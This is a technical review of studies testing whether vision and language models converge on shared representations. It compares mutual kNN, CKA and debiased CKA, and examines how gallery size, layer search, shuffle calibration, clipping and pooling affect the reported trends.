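Here $\bar{K}$ and $\bar{L}$ are the centered kernels, and $\alpha(i,j)$ is 1 if item $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbors of item $i$ in both models and 0 otherwise. When $k$ covers the whole gallery, the formula gives ordinary CKA. Replacing each product $\bar{K}_{ij}\bar{L}_{ij}$ in the sum by 1 gives mutual kNN, apart from a constant factor.

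The trend across models was inconclusive with large $k$ and clearer with smaller $k$, which the authors describe as alignment increasing locally. Koepke and colleagues, by contrast, find that the trend disappears in small neighborhoods.

The two results are compatible because they cover different ranges of neighborhood size relative to the gallery. In the gallery of 1,024 used by Huh and colleagues, 1,000 neighbors is 98 percent of the items, 100 is 10 percent, and the ten used in the main experiment is 1 percent. Koepke and colleagues started at 1 percent and went down to 0.001 percent. Across both studies, the trend is weak when neighborhoods include nearly the whole gallery, clear at around 1 percent, and weak or absent at 0.001 percent. This comparison is approximate because the measures differ and Huh and colleagues standardized the trend before plotting it. "Local" in the 2024 paper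 therefore means roughly what "coarse" means in the reanalysis. Koepke and colleagues make the same point about Gröger and colleagues, who also found agreement in local neighborhoods of about 1 percent.

Koepke and colleagues added most of this emphasis on relative size when they revised their paper. In the April 2026 abstract, they called the evidence for convergence "fragile" and wrote that alignment degrades substantially as the dataset grows. They suggested that models of different modalities may learn equally rich representations, "just not the same one". In the revised abstract, they write that alignment collapses unless $k$ grows in proportion to the data, and they make the narrower claim that the models share coarse structure without evidence of convergence. The revision is the better account because a reader of the April abstract could conclude that more data makes the models less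 alike.

### The crossing law

*From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) replies that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale. Its argument relies on a theorem, which it calls the crossing law, about how two models come to have different neighbors.

An item has $k$ nearest neighbors in model A and $k$ in model B. For any distance $\theta$ in model B, $X$ is the number of A's neighbors that lie farther than $\theta$ from the item in B, and $Y$ is the number of other items that lie within $\theta$ of it in B. The number of A's neighbors that are missing from B's neighbor set always lies between $X$ and $Y$.

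For example, let $k = 10$, $X = 3$ and $Y = 4$. Then $10 - 3 + 4 = 11$ items lie within $\theta$ in model B, and these include B's ten nearest neighbors. The three neighbors beyond $\theta$ have dropped out, and at most four new items can have come in, so either three or four of the ten neighbors have changed.

The theorem then chooses $\theta$ so that $X$ and $Y$ have the same expected value, $\kappa$. If the items are independent draws, the expected number of replaced neighbors differs from $\kappa$ by at most $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$. The expected score for the item is therefore

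$$s \approx 1 - \frac{\kappa}{k}.$$

The models share one fewer neighbor each time an item crosses the neighborhood boundary, so the score depends on how many items lie near that boundary and how far model B displaces them.

At $k = 10$ the approximation is loose. A score of 0.135 means that about 8.65 of the ten neighbors are replaced. The approximation permits an error of about two neighbors, which is more than the 1.35 that the models share. The law is more useful for understanding why scores change than for predicting them.

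With the same $k$, a larger gallery shrinks the neighborhood around each query, so the score depends on shorter distances. Koepke and colleagues report that when the gallery grew from 1,024 items to a million, the average cosine similarity of a query to its nearest neighbor rose from 0.799 to 0.906 in DINOv2 and from 0.502 to 0.757 in OpenLLaMA. For vectors of length one, the distance is $\sqrt{2 - 2c}$, where $c$ is the cosine. The nearest neighbor is therefore only about 30 percent closer in either model, although the gallery is almost a thousand times larger. The space around a query then contains so many items that a modest disagreement about distances can replace nearly all of its closest neighbors.

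The score need not fall, however. The heuristic calculation behind the conjecture about very large galleries in *From Plato to Aristotle* gives

$$1 - s \approx \frac{d}{2}\,\sigma(r),$$

where $r$ is the distance to the boundary, $d$ is the number of independent directions in which the data vary, and $\sigma(r)$ is the typical disagreement about distances near $r$, divided by $r$. If the disagreement shrinks in proportion to the distance, $\sigma$ is constant and the score stays flat as the gallery grows. If it shrinks faster, the score rises. The score falls if the disagreement shrinks more slowly than the distance, as it would if model B displaced every item by about the same amount. A falling score is thus partly a fact about the models, because it depends on how well they agree at short range compared with long range.

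### The test on COCO

*From Plato to Aristotle* also reports measurements on nested sets of 256 to 16,384 COCO images. With $k = 10$, the relative neighborhood size falls from 3.9 percent in the smallest set to 0.06 percent in the largest. The median score for 15 pairs of a vision model and a language model fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

The authors summarized each decline by the slope of the log of the score against the log of $n$. A slope of 0 means the score doesn't depend on the size of the set, and a slope of $-1$ means the score halves whenever the set doubles.

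| Pairs | Median slope at $k = 10$ | Change in score when $n$ doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M language models trained from different random seeds | −0.01 | −1% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | −14% |
| A vision model and a language model | −0.57 | −33% |
| Unrelated representations (chance) | −1.00 | −50% |

The Pythia models differ only in the random seed of their training, and their agreement hardly depends on the size of the evaluation set. The vision models are more informative because they show that scores within a modality can also fall as the set grows. At a slope of −0.21, a score drops by more than half between 256 and 16,384 images. Scores between vision and language models fall much faster, but the difference is one of degree.

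The authors also tested whether $k/n$ is the right way to express scale. For the same $k/n$, median scores with $k = 100$ were within 4 percent of those with $k = 10$. With $k = 1$ they differed by up to 19 percent, so the ratio works less well for a single neighbor. In a follow-up experiment, the authors replaced the language models with sentence encoders, which produce one vector per sentence. They fixed their prediction and its tolerance beforehand, and the scores again depended almost entirely on $k/n$ for both $k = 10$ and $k = 100$.

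However, they did not confirm the crossing law as a predictor. They had planned to test its predictions on new data, but this required estimating how the two models' distances relate, and every estimation method they tried failed a preliminary check on synthetic data. They therefore present the COCO slopes as measurements. The theorem holds under its assumptions, and $k/n$ is a good guide to comparable scores, but it is still unknown how much of a given fall the law can predict.

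### Falling scores and rising multiples of chance

In the same COCO results, the median score for vision and language rises from 2.3 times chance with 256 items to 14 times chance with 16,384, while the score itself falls by more than 90 percent. Chance falls from $10/255$, or 0.039, to $10/16{,}383$, or 0.00061. Any slope between 0 and −1 produces this combination, because the score then falls more slowly than chance does.

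The experiment with 15 million items gives a more extreme version:

| Gallery | $k$ | Score | Chance level | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 256 items | 10 | 0.091 | 0.039 | 2.3 |
| COCO, 16,384 items | 10 | 0.0085 | 0.00061 | 14 |
| Wikipedia, 1,024 items | 10 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 14 |
| LAION, 15 million items | 10 | 0.008 | 0.00000067 | 12,000 |
| Wikipedia, 1,024 items | 1 | 0.058 | 0.00098 | 59 |
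| LAION, 15 million items | 1 | 0.001 | 0.000000067 | 15,000 |

Koepke and colleagues report a score of about 800 times chance for 15 million items, but their own scores give about 12,000 times chance at $k = 10$ and about 15,000 at $k = 1$. The $k = 1$ score is rounded, so that multiple could be anywhere from 7,500 to 22,500. They may have used the wrong gallery size, because dividing 0.008 by 0.00001, the chance level for a million items at $k = 10$, gives 800. The error doesn't affect their argument that a high multiple of chance can accompany very little overlap.

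The multiple keeps growing with gallery size, which means that the models agree on coarse categories and, to some extent, on finer distinctions such as groups within groups. If they agreed only on a fixed set of equal categories, each model would pick at random within the right category, and the multiple would stop growing at about the number of categories. Sixteen categories would give about 16 times chance in a gallery of any size. Near-duplicates could account for much of the growth in the web gallery, but they are a less likely explanation for the sixfold growth on COCO, which is far smaller.

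"Coarse" is therefore a matter of degree. As the detail gets finer, agreement between vision and language models makes up a smaller and smaller share of what each model represents, but it does not stop at any particular level of detail.

### Which part of the fall comes from the models

Adding items to the gallery changes neither model. The vector for the lighthouse is the same with 1,024 items as with 15 million, and so is its similarity to any other given item. The fall from 0.135 to 0.008 shows that a score based on the nearest 1 percent of items cannot be used to infer agreement on the nearest 0.00007 percent. It does not show that the models lost alignment. The size of the fall also depends on choices unrelated to the models. For instance, the 15 million items come from the general web while the queries come from Wikipedia, so a given $k/n$ need not correspond to the same closeness in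 both sources.

The same increase in gallery size that removed almost all agreement between vision and language models left most of the agreement between two language models or two vision models intact. Choices of scale cannot explain this difference. Models of the same kind reproduce many of the same fine distinctions, so these distinctions are not simply random noise in each model. This is strong evidence against the claim that current vision and language models already have nearly the same kernel on these data.

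The fall in scores is weaker evidence about its cause, because captions omit detail that only the vision model receives. Scores still fell when the descriptions were long, which makes missing detail less likely to be the full explanation, but even 478 words leave out much of a photograph.

Low agreement at fine scales also does not refute a hypothesis about the direction of change. Models could be converging on broad categories before finer ones, so that fine agreement is low today but rises later. If so, better language models should share more of their closest neighbors with vision models than weaker ones do, even if the numbers are small. The lack of such a trend at $k = 10$ on a million items is evidence against this version of the hypothesis, although scores so close to zero give the test little power to detect a gradual rise. The saturation that Koepke and colleagues report for recent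 language models on some benchmarks is also evidence against it.

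## How model size, layer search and preprocessing can create a trend

Mutual kNN has the same chance level for every pair of models in the 2024 plot, because that level depends only on $k$ and $n$, but the chance level of CKA varies between pairs. Two unrelated models can have a substantial CKA, which tends to be higher for larger models. Larger language models also usually predict text better, so CKA could rise with language performance even if the captions had nothing to do with the images.

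Gröger and colleagues attribute this to two features of larger models. Their vectors have more dimensions, which raises the chance level of CKA. They also have more layers, so a search for the best-matching pair of layers is more likely to find a high score by chance.

### Why unrelated representations have a positive CKA

The numerator of CKA sums the products of matching entries in two centered kernels. Each diagonal entry compares an item with itself and equals the squared length of that item's centered vector, so it is never negative. The products of these diagonal entries therefore raise the total no matter which caption goes with which image.

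Averaging over all possible shuffles shows by how much. Let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the sums of the diagonal entries in the two kernels. After a shuffle, each diagonal entry of one kernel meets a random diagonal entry of the other, so the diagonal contributes $t_A t_B/n$ on average. Centering makes every row sum to zero, which means that the off-diagonal entries add up to $-t_A$ in one kernel and $-t_B$ in the other. They meet at random over $n(n-1)$ positions and contribute $t_A t_B/(n(n-1))$. The average total is

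$$\frac{t_A t_B}{n} + \frac{t_A t_B}{n(n-1)} = \frac{t_A t_B}{n-1}.$$

Shuffling reorders the entries of a kernel without changing them, so the denominator of CKA stays the same. Dividing by it gives the exact chance level, which *From Plato to Aristotle* states in this form:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{CKA}] = \frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_A\,\text{PR}_B}}{n-1}, \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\bar{K})^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\bar{K}\bar{K})}.$$

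PR is the participation ratio, a measure of effective dimension. If the vectors vary equally in $r$ directions and not at all in others, PR equals $r$. If one direction accounts for nearly all the variation, PR is close to 1. In the toy example of six image-caption pairs, each model has one number per item, so PR is 1 for both models and the chance level is 1/5, or 0.20.

### How width raises the score

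Isotropic noise, meaning random vectors that vary equally in all directions, makes the effect easy to calculate. A sample of $n$ such vectors with $d$ numbers each has a participation ratio of about $nd/(n+d)$. With $n = 1{,}024$, this is about 439 for $d = 768$, the width of DINOv2-base, and about 819 for $d = 4{,}096$, the width of the language model Pythia-6.9B. The chance level is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{439 \times 819}}{1023} \approx 0.59.$$

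If both sets of vectors had 768 numbers, it would be 0.43. Widening one of two unrelated models thus adds 0.16 to their CKA.

Width also inflates the score when the two models do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of items, the CKA of two noisy copies of one signal approaches 1 as the vectors get longer, however weak the signal. In their setup, the score with two models of width $d$ is roughly

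$$\frac{d + cn}{d + n},$$

where $c$ is the CKA that unlimited data would give. Suppose $c = 0.25$. With 1,024 items, models of width 768 would score about 0.57, and models of width 4,096 would score about 0.85, although both pairs share equally much.

Trained models have a lower chance level than noise because their vectors vary mostly in a few hundred directions. The highest participation ratio of any layer is 242–249 in the three largest BLOOMZ models and 92–167 in the Pythia models. When *From Plato to Aristotle* pairs BLOOMZ, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA-1 models with 17 vision models, the highest chance level across layers averages about 0.13 to 0.22. That is far below 0.59 but still a large part of the measured score. For the largest BLOOMZ model, the best CKA over all layers averages 0.384, and shuffled captions would give nearly half of that.

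The formula uses effective dimension rather than width, so a wider model has a higher chance level only if its extra dimensions let its representations of the inputs vary in more directions. In practice, wider models often do have a higher effective dimension. Gröger and colleagues compared vision models of different widths from the same family and found that the CKA score needed to count as better than chance rose with the models' combined width (a correlation of 0.88).

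Some measures avoid this problem. Chance level stays at 0.0098 for mutual kNN however many dimensions the vectors have, because mutual kNN counts shared neighbors and ignores each item's similarity to itself. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two models' lists of pairwise distances, also stays near zero for unrelated representations, whatever their number of dimensions.

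### How a search over layers raises the score

Even if every score were pure noise, the highest score from 3,000 pairs of layers would tend to exceed the highest from 300. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum over $M$ pairs of layers is at most

$$\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M},$$

where $\mu$ is the average chance score, $\sigma$ describes how much chance scores vary, and $C$ is a constant. They also simulated pairs of models whose layers contained only independent noise. The highest CKA rose as the number of layers in each model grew from 2 to 128.

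This effect grows slowly, with the square root of the logarithm of the number of layer pairs searched, and it is small when chance scores vary little. For mutual kNN with 1,024 items and $k = 10$, the standard deviation of scores after shuffling is about 0.001. Searching 360 independent pairs of layers would raise the expected chance score by about three standard deviations, from 0.0098 to roughly 0.013. Searching 3,200 pairs would add less than 0.001 more. Neighboring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect further. Chance gains from searching layers therefore cannot explain a mutual kNN trend that reaches 0.16.

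### Calibration by shuffling

To remove both effects, Gröger and colleagues calibrate their results by measuring how high the whole procedure scores on mismatched images and captions.

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers with the correct captions, and keep the maximum, $T$.
2. Shuffle the captions once, and apply the same shuffle to every layer of the language model.
3. Recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the new maximum.
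4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new shuffles, 200 to 500 times in total.
5. Sort these maxima together with $T$, and take the value 95 percent of the way up the list as the threshold $\tau$. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st of 201 values.
6. Rescale the original maximum so that $\tau$ becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1:

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

Using the same shuffle for all layers preserves the resemblance between layers of the same model. Shuffling each layer separately would treat the layers as unrelated and overstate how high the maximum can get by chance. The maximum also has to be taken after the shuffle, because in the simulations, calibrating each pair of layers separately and then taking the highest result still produced scores that grew with depth.

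The rescaling works well in the idealized case of two noisy copies of one signal. The chance levels for widths 768 and 4,096 are about 0.43 and 0.80, and the scores were 0.57 and 0.85. Subtracting the chance level from each score and dividing by the remaining distance to 1 gives 0.25 in both cases, which is the true value. (The threshold $\tau$ lies slightly above the average chance level, but the difference is small with 1,024 items.)

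A shuffle test is valid only if the items are interchangeable. If a dataset contained many pictures of the same few subjects, the shuffles would have to preserve those groups.

### The reanalysis of 204 model pairs

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to their 204 pairs of vision and language models from the 2024 setup. For each measure, they computed the correlation between the alignment score and the language model's rank in text prediction. They also included Procrustes similarity, which measures how closely two sets of vectors match after the best possible rotation. Calibrating it takes much more computation, so for this measure they used only 48 pairs, combining 12 language models with four sizes of DINOv2.

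| Measure | Model pairs | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 204 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA | 48 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Procrustes | 48 | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, $k = 10$ | 204 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, $k = 100$ | 204 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(The authors list the second row as the RV coefficient, an older statistic that equals CKA when the vectors are centered.)

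The trend in mutual kNN, the main measure in the 2024 paper, is almost unchanged after correction, which is strong evidence that neither model size nor layer search produced the original plot. CKA and Procrustes lose about half or more of their correlation. From this contrast, Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on local neighborhoods but not on the full geometry.

The contrast is real in their data, but two details make it less stark. The calibrated CKA scores, which they describe as showing no systematic increase, still have a correlation of 0.45, a moderate upward trend. Calibration also did not remove the alignment itself. With correctly paired captions, all 204 pairs scored significantly above shuffled data on both kinds of measure. The dispute is therefore about whether overall geometric agreement grows as language models improve, not whether it exists.

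The results were similar when the threshold was set at the 90 or 99 percent level, and whether the language models were ranked or compared by their actual text-prediction scores. The contrast was also similar when language models were compared with video models. Calibrated CKA showed no trend, while mutual kNN rose with language-model capability for the larger video models.

### The dispute over calibrating a maximum

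*From Plato to Aristotle* objects that the calibration can remove or reverse a real trend. The raw score is the highest CKA across all pairs of layers, and the threshold is close to the highest chance level across all pairs. The two maxima can come from different pairs, in which case the calibration corrects one pair's score by another pair's chance level.

The test used four families of language models, each paired with the same 17 vision models. The trend for a family is the rank correlation between language-model size and alignment, computed for each vision model and then averaged over all 17. A trend of 1 means alignment rose at every step up in size, and −1 means it fell at every step. The table gives the trends for CKA.

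| Family | Number of sizes | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum | Calibrated, middle layers | Calibrated, last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 5 | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 3 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 7 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Calibrating the maximum removed most or all of the trend in BLOOMZ and OpenLLaMA, reversed it in LLaMA-1, and left it nearly intact in Pythia. At fixed layers, the calibrated trend was positive in every family. Calibrating the maximum changed the mutual kNN trends by at most 0.03.

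BLOOMZ is the clearest case of the mismatch between layers. The chance level is highest in the first two layers of the language model for four of the five sizes, while the best matches with vision models come mostly from the last tenth of the network. From the smallest model to the largest, the average raw maximum rose from 0.336 to 0.384, and the threshold rose from 0.135 to 0.184. These gains are almost equal, so the calibrated trend disappeared. But the threshold for the layers that produced the maximum stayed between 0.107 and 0.121, and subtracting it instead left a trend of 0.76.

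LLaMA-1 has the largest reversal, but the mismatch explains it less well. Its highest chance levels occur about 80 to 88 percent of the way through the network, which is also where the best matches occur. From 7 to 30 billion parameters, the threshold rose by 0.033 and the raw maximum by only 0.014. Calibrating each pair of layers against its own threshold before taking the maximum avoids the mismatch. The trend had been predicted to stay positive under this method, but it fell to −0.88. The raw trend for LLaMA-1's best layers therefore probably came from rising effective dimension, as Gröger and colleagues' account suggests.

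In Pythia, the raw maximum rose by a median of 0.024 with each doubling of the number of parameters, while the threshold rose by only 0.0063, so calibration had little effect on the trend. This contradicted the main prediction, recorded before the models were downloaded, that calibration would lower the trend by at least 0.10. Forecasts of each threshold, made from the features of single models, were more successful. Combined with the raw scores, they were enough to predict which of two models would score higher after calibration in 352 of 357 comparisons, and all 352 predictions were correct.

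These experiments also change the explanation of the depth confound. In trained models, the threshold depends mainly on whether some layer has an unusually high effective dimension, so adding layers that lack this property would hardly change it. Across 136 model pairs, the average maximum after shuffling exceeded the highest chance level of any single pair of layers by a mean of only 0.00006. The difference would be much larger if extra layers mattered mainly by creating more opportunities for a high score by chance.

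Fixing the layers in advance avoids the search, but the middle layer of a small model may not correspond to the same stage of processing as the middle layer of a large one. The choice of layer also strongly affects the scores. On 1,024 COCO images, using the vision models' last layer instead of their middle layer raised the median mutual kNN with language models from 0.043 to 0.144. A trend at two fixed depths therefore does not show whether the best-matching layers become more similar.

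One fixed-layer result favors Gröger and colleagues. *From Plato to Aristotle* compared vision models of different sizes at the last layer and found a trend of −0.04 for CKA minus its chance level, but 0.71 for mutual kNN. The same contrast between the measures therefore appeared without any search over layers. The paper suggests that rising chance levels might be responsible here too, but it did not test this.

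They also had difficulty reproducing the size of the original effect. Across 187 pairs from BLOOMZ, LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA, the correlation between CKA and the ranking of language models fell from 0.50 to 0.40 after calibration, while the correlation for mutual kNN stayed at 0.51. CKA's drop exceeded mutual kNN's by 0.10 (95 percent interval −0.02 to 0.24), compared with 0.40 in the original reanalysis. The two sets of models overlap, but only the original includes LLaMA-65B, so a few large models may account for part of the gap.

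Together, the experiments weaken the argument that global convergence is absent because the CKA trend disappears. They do not establish global convergence either, because the results change with the family and the layers, so *From Plato to Aristotle* calls the question open.

### Removing the bias from CKA directly

Since the bias comes from the self-comparisons on the diagonal, another remedy is to leave them out. Debiased CKA sets the diagonals of both kernels to zero and adjusts for the row and overall averages. With $K^\circ$ and $L^\circ$ as the resulting kernels and $\mathbf{1}$ as a column of ones, it uses

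$$U(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\operatorname{tr}(K^\circ L^\circ) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top K^\circ \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top L^\circ \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top K^\circ L^\circ \mathbf{1}\right]$$

and divides $U(K,L)$ by $\sqrt{U(K,K)\,U(L,L)}$, in the same way as ordinary CKA. The average after shuffling is exactly zero, whatever the effective dimension. *From Plato to Aristotle* also gives the typical size of chance fluctuations as $\sqrt{2/(n(n-3))}$, which is about 0.0014 for 1,024 items.

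This correction requires no shuffling. It gives every pair of layers the same chance level, so a search over layers no longer favors those with high effective dimension. It applies only to CKA, whereas calibration works with any bounded measure. In simulations with 1,024 items, Gröger and colleagues found that their calibrated CKA closely matched the debiased version, both for unrelated representations and for those that shared a signal.

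On trained models, debiased CKA gives mostly positive trends. For the best pair of layers, *From Plato to Aristotle* reports trends of 0.83 in BLOOMZ, 0.38 in OpenLLaMA, 0.90 in Pythia and −0.38 in LLaMA-1. The negative value for LLaMA-1 is further evidence that its raw CKA trend of 0.68 came from the bias. At fixed layers, the trend was at least 0.50 in all four families.

The two groups got different results when they calibrated debiased CKA as well, and nobody has found out why. Gröger and colleagues report that its correlation with the ranking of language models fell from 0.65 to −0.01. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, it fell from 0.37 to 0.36. In theory, the change should be small, because calibration should subtract nearly the same tiny amount from every model pair's score. It could eliminate a correlation of 0.65 only if the scores differed by similarly tiny amounts, or if something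 else in the calculation differed.

Debiased CKA already has a chance level of zero, so the correlation of 0.65 may be the more informative figure in Gröger and colleagues' data. If it is right, removing the bias lowers the correlation from 0.86 but leaves a clear trend in global similarity.

### Clipping and pooling

The 2024 protocol clips extreme values before comparing kernels. *From Plato to Aristotle* repeated the comparison for BLOOMZ without clipping but still scaled every vector to length one. The following trends are for the middle layers, with the average score from shuffled data subtracted.

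| Measure | With clipping | Without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.70 | −1.00 |
| Mutual kNN | 0.84 | −0.92 |

The models, images, captions and layers were the same in both columns. Without clipping, CKA fell with each increase in model size for all 17 vision models. The reversal for mutual kNN matters more for the 2024 result because it shows that a trend can depend on preprocessing even when the measure's chance level is constant.

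With clipping, CKA averaged between 0.113 and 0.130 above chance across the five model sizes, compared with 0.007 to 0.014 without it. Mutual kNN averaged 0.034 to 0.041 above chance with clipping and 0.018 to 0.024 without it. Clipping revealed agreement that was otherwise hard to detect, presumably because a few very large numbers had dominated the similarities between captions. If those numbers carry little information about a caption's content and become more dominant in larger models, the unclipped scores would fall with model size even as the rest of the representation improved.

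That is a reasonable argument for clipping, but the large numbers are still part of the representation, so the 2024 trend is better described as a trend in clipped representations. Anyone making a claim about the kernel that a language model uses would have to include the large numbers or explain why they can be left out.

Clipping also matters for the best pair of layers, at least for CKA. Without clipping, the trends before calibration were 0.43 in BLOOMZ, 0.68 in Pythia, −0.26 in OpenLLaMA and −0.50 in LLaMA-1, so only two of the four families showed a rise. Calibration reduced Pythia's unclipped trend from 0.68 to −0.06, but barely changed its clipped trend.

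Pooling, the step that combines the vectors of a caption's tokens into one, also affects the result. Huh and colleagues found no strong alignment when they used the last token alone. A plausible explanation is that the last token's vector has to support a prediction of the next token, which after a complete caption may be a line break or the start of an unrelated sentence, while the average retains more of what the caption described. This does not undermine the result, but it limits the claim to a summary that the researchers computed from the language model's vectors. Other summaries of the same vectors agree much less with vision models.

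### How many models each trend rests on

A trend within a family depends on very few language models. The scores for three sizes can fall in only six orders, so even a perfect rise would happen by chance one time in six. Therefore no result for LLaMA-1 or OpenLLaMA alone, including the reversal from 0.68 to −0.85, can be statistically significant by the usual standard. BLOOMZ and Pythia are more informative, because five sizes have 120 possible orders and seven have 5,040.

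Adding vision models does not make up for having few language models. The 17 vision models in *From Plato to Aristotle* show that a result does not depend on one particular image encoder, but all of them are compared with the same three LLaMA-1 models. If the 13-billion-parameter model had an unusual layer, it would affect all 17 comparisons. The 204 pairs in the reanalysis by Gröger and colleagues likewise contain far fewer than 204 independent observations.

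The evidence is uneven even for BLOOMZ. The clipped CKA trend of 0.70 in the middle layers has a one-sided p-value of 0.117, so it could easily be chance. The unclipped trend of −1.00 has a two-sided p-value of 0.017. For mutual kNN, the one-sided p-value of the rise is 0.025 and the two-sided p-value of the fall is 0.033. None of these p-values is corrected for the number of tests run.

Comparing models within a family also does not isolate the effect of size. In LLaMA-1, the larger models are both wider and deeper, and the 30-billion-parameter model learned from more text than the smaller ones. In one test, *From Plato to Aristotle* separated width from the other differences by reducing every model's vectors to their 128 main directions of variation, which made all models equally wide. With clipping and with the chance level subtracted, the BLOOMZ trend for CKA stayed the same in the middle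 layers and fell by only 0.07 in the last layers. Width is therefore unlikely to explain that trend at fixed layers.

Pythia is the best-controlled comparison of the four. Its seven models were trained on the same data in the same order, and their depth does not increase steadily with size. The model with 410 million parameters has 24 blocks of layers, while the one with a billion has 16. With clipping, the calibrated trends for CKA, debiased CKA and mutual kNN all lie between 0.80 and 1.00, both for the best pair of layers and at the two fixed depths.

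## What different similarity measures compare

Mutual kNN and CKA can give different results for the same two models, even after a correction for chance, because they compare different relations among the items. Much of the 2026 dispute is about how to interpret these differences.

### What each measure keeps and ignores

RSA is the rank correlation between two models' lists of pairwise distances. In a gallery of 1,024 items, it covers all 523,776 pairs.

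The other is spanning-tree overlap, which compares two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all $n$ items in a set with $n-1$ links, called edges, whose total length is as small as possible. It is built by going through all pairs of items from closest to farthest and adding an edge whenever it joins two groups that are still separate. The overlap is the share of edges that the two models' trees have in common.

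| Measure | What it compares | What can change without affecting the score |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN | Which $k$ items are nearest to each item | All distances, as long as each item keeps the same neighbors |
| Spanning-tree overlap | Which $n-1$ edges connect all the items | All distances, as long as the tree keeps the same edges |
| RSA | The order of all pairwise distances | All distances, as long as their order stays the same |
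| CKA | The entries of the two centered kernels | Only the overall scale of the distances |

Suppose four items lie at 0, 1, 3 and 7 in one model and at 0, 1, 3 and 100 in another. The six distances between them are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7 in the first model, and 1, 2, 3, 97, 99 and 100 in the second. Their order is the same, so RSA is 1, and the models also have identical neighbors and identical trees. CKA is lower. With one number per item it equals the squared correlation between the two sets of positions:

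$$\text{CKA} = \frac{424^2}{28.75 \times 7306} \approx 0.86.$$

Here 424 is the sum of the products of the centered positions, and 28.75 and 7,306 are the sums of their squares. CKA is below 1 only because the last item is much farther from the others in the second model.

Conversely, two models can share the same large-scale layout but have different nearest neighbors. Suppose one model places a robin, a sparrow and an eagle at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and a van, a bus and a truck at 100, 101 and 103. Another model swaps the sparrow with the eagle and the bus with the truck. Every item then has a different nearest neighbor in the two models, but the large gap between birds and vehicles is the same.

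| Measure | Last item moved from 7 to 100 | Swaps among birds and among vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN, $k = 1$ | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual kNN, $k = 2$ | 1 | 1 |
| Spanning-tree overlap | 1 | 0.40 |
| RSA | 1 | 0.73 |
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.999 |

*From Plato to Aristotle* orders such criteria by strength. If two models have the same distances up to a common scale, which is what a CKA of exactly 1 means, they also have the same order of distances. If they have the same order of distances, they have the same neighbors at every $k$ and the same spanning tree. None of these implications works in reverse. Neighbor sets and spanning trees don't determine each other, so neither criterion is stronger than the other.

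This ordering holds only for perfect agreement, which no pair of vision and language models comes close to. With partial agreement, a high score on a stronger criterion does not guarantee a high score on a weaker one. The birds and vehicles example has a CKA of 0.999 but no shared nearest neighbors.

### Why the 2024 study used mutual kNN

When Huh and colleagues first tried CKA, the trend was very weak even among models of the same modality. They concluded that CKA was too strict for their purpose because it depends on the precise similarity between unrelated items, "such as an orange and Bill Gates", which mutual kNN ignores.

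This is a reasonable argument, since most pairs in a varied gallery have little to do with each other. With ten neighbors per item, at most 10,240 of the 523,776 pairs are neighbors in a given model, or about 2 percent. The other 98 percent dominate RSA. Training data also contain little information about unrelated pairs. In the idealized case that Huh and colleagues analyzed, a kernel entry depends on how often two things occur together, which is hard to estimate when they almost never do. Two models could disagree about the orange and Bill Gates only because neither had enough data.

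The hypothesis predicts that models converge on a common kernel, which includes the similarities between unrelated items. Mutual kNN leaves these out, though some of them are meaningful. For example, a representation may place animals as a group closer to people than to vehicles, but comparing ten neighbors per item barely captures this.

Researchers who try several measures and then feature one that shows the expected trend are more likely to report a trend that is due to chance or specific to that measure. Huh and colleagues reduced this risk by disclosing the CKA result and plotting several other measures in an appendix. They found that the strength of the cross-modal trend depended on the measure and on how the vision models had been trained.

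Later results make chance an unlikely explanation. Gröger and colleagues tested three measures with neighborhoods of 10 to 100 items: mutual kNN, CKNNA (the variant of CKA restricted to shared neighbors) and cycle-kNN, which checks whether neighbor relations hold in both directions between two models. After calibration, all of these scores still rose with language-model performance, with correlations between 0.74 and 0.87. This confirmation is only partly independent, because the models and Wikipedia pairs came from the original study and all three measures are based on neighbors.

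The same reanalysis found a correlation of 0.86 for CKA before calibration. A small but steady rise in scores would fit both this high correlation and the report of a very weak trend, because a correlation measures how steadily scores rise, not how far.

The trend is therefore probably not just an artifact of the chosen measure. But with this measure, it can show only that better language models share more neighbors with vision models.

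### Shared neighbors without shared distances

Gröger and colleagues turned this narrower claim into the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks are converging to "shared local neighborhood relationships". They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. Their main evidence is that calibration preserved the trend in mutual kNN but removed much of the trend in CKA.

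They add that models agree on which items are neighbors but not on how close those neighbors are. To test this, they used a version of CKA in which the similarity of two items at distance $d$ is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The bandwidth $\sigma$ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance, so a small $\sigma$ should make the score depend on distances within the immediate neighborhood. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the calibrated scores fell to about zero, and most model pairs did no better than chance. Mutual kNN scores remained significant at every neighborhood size.

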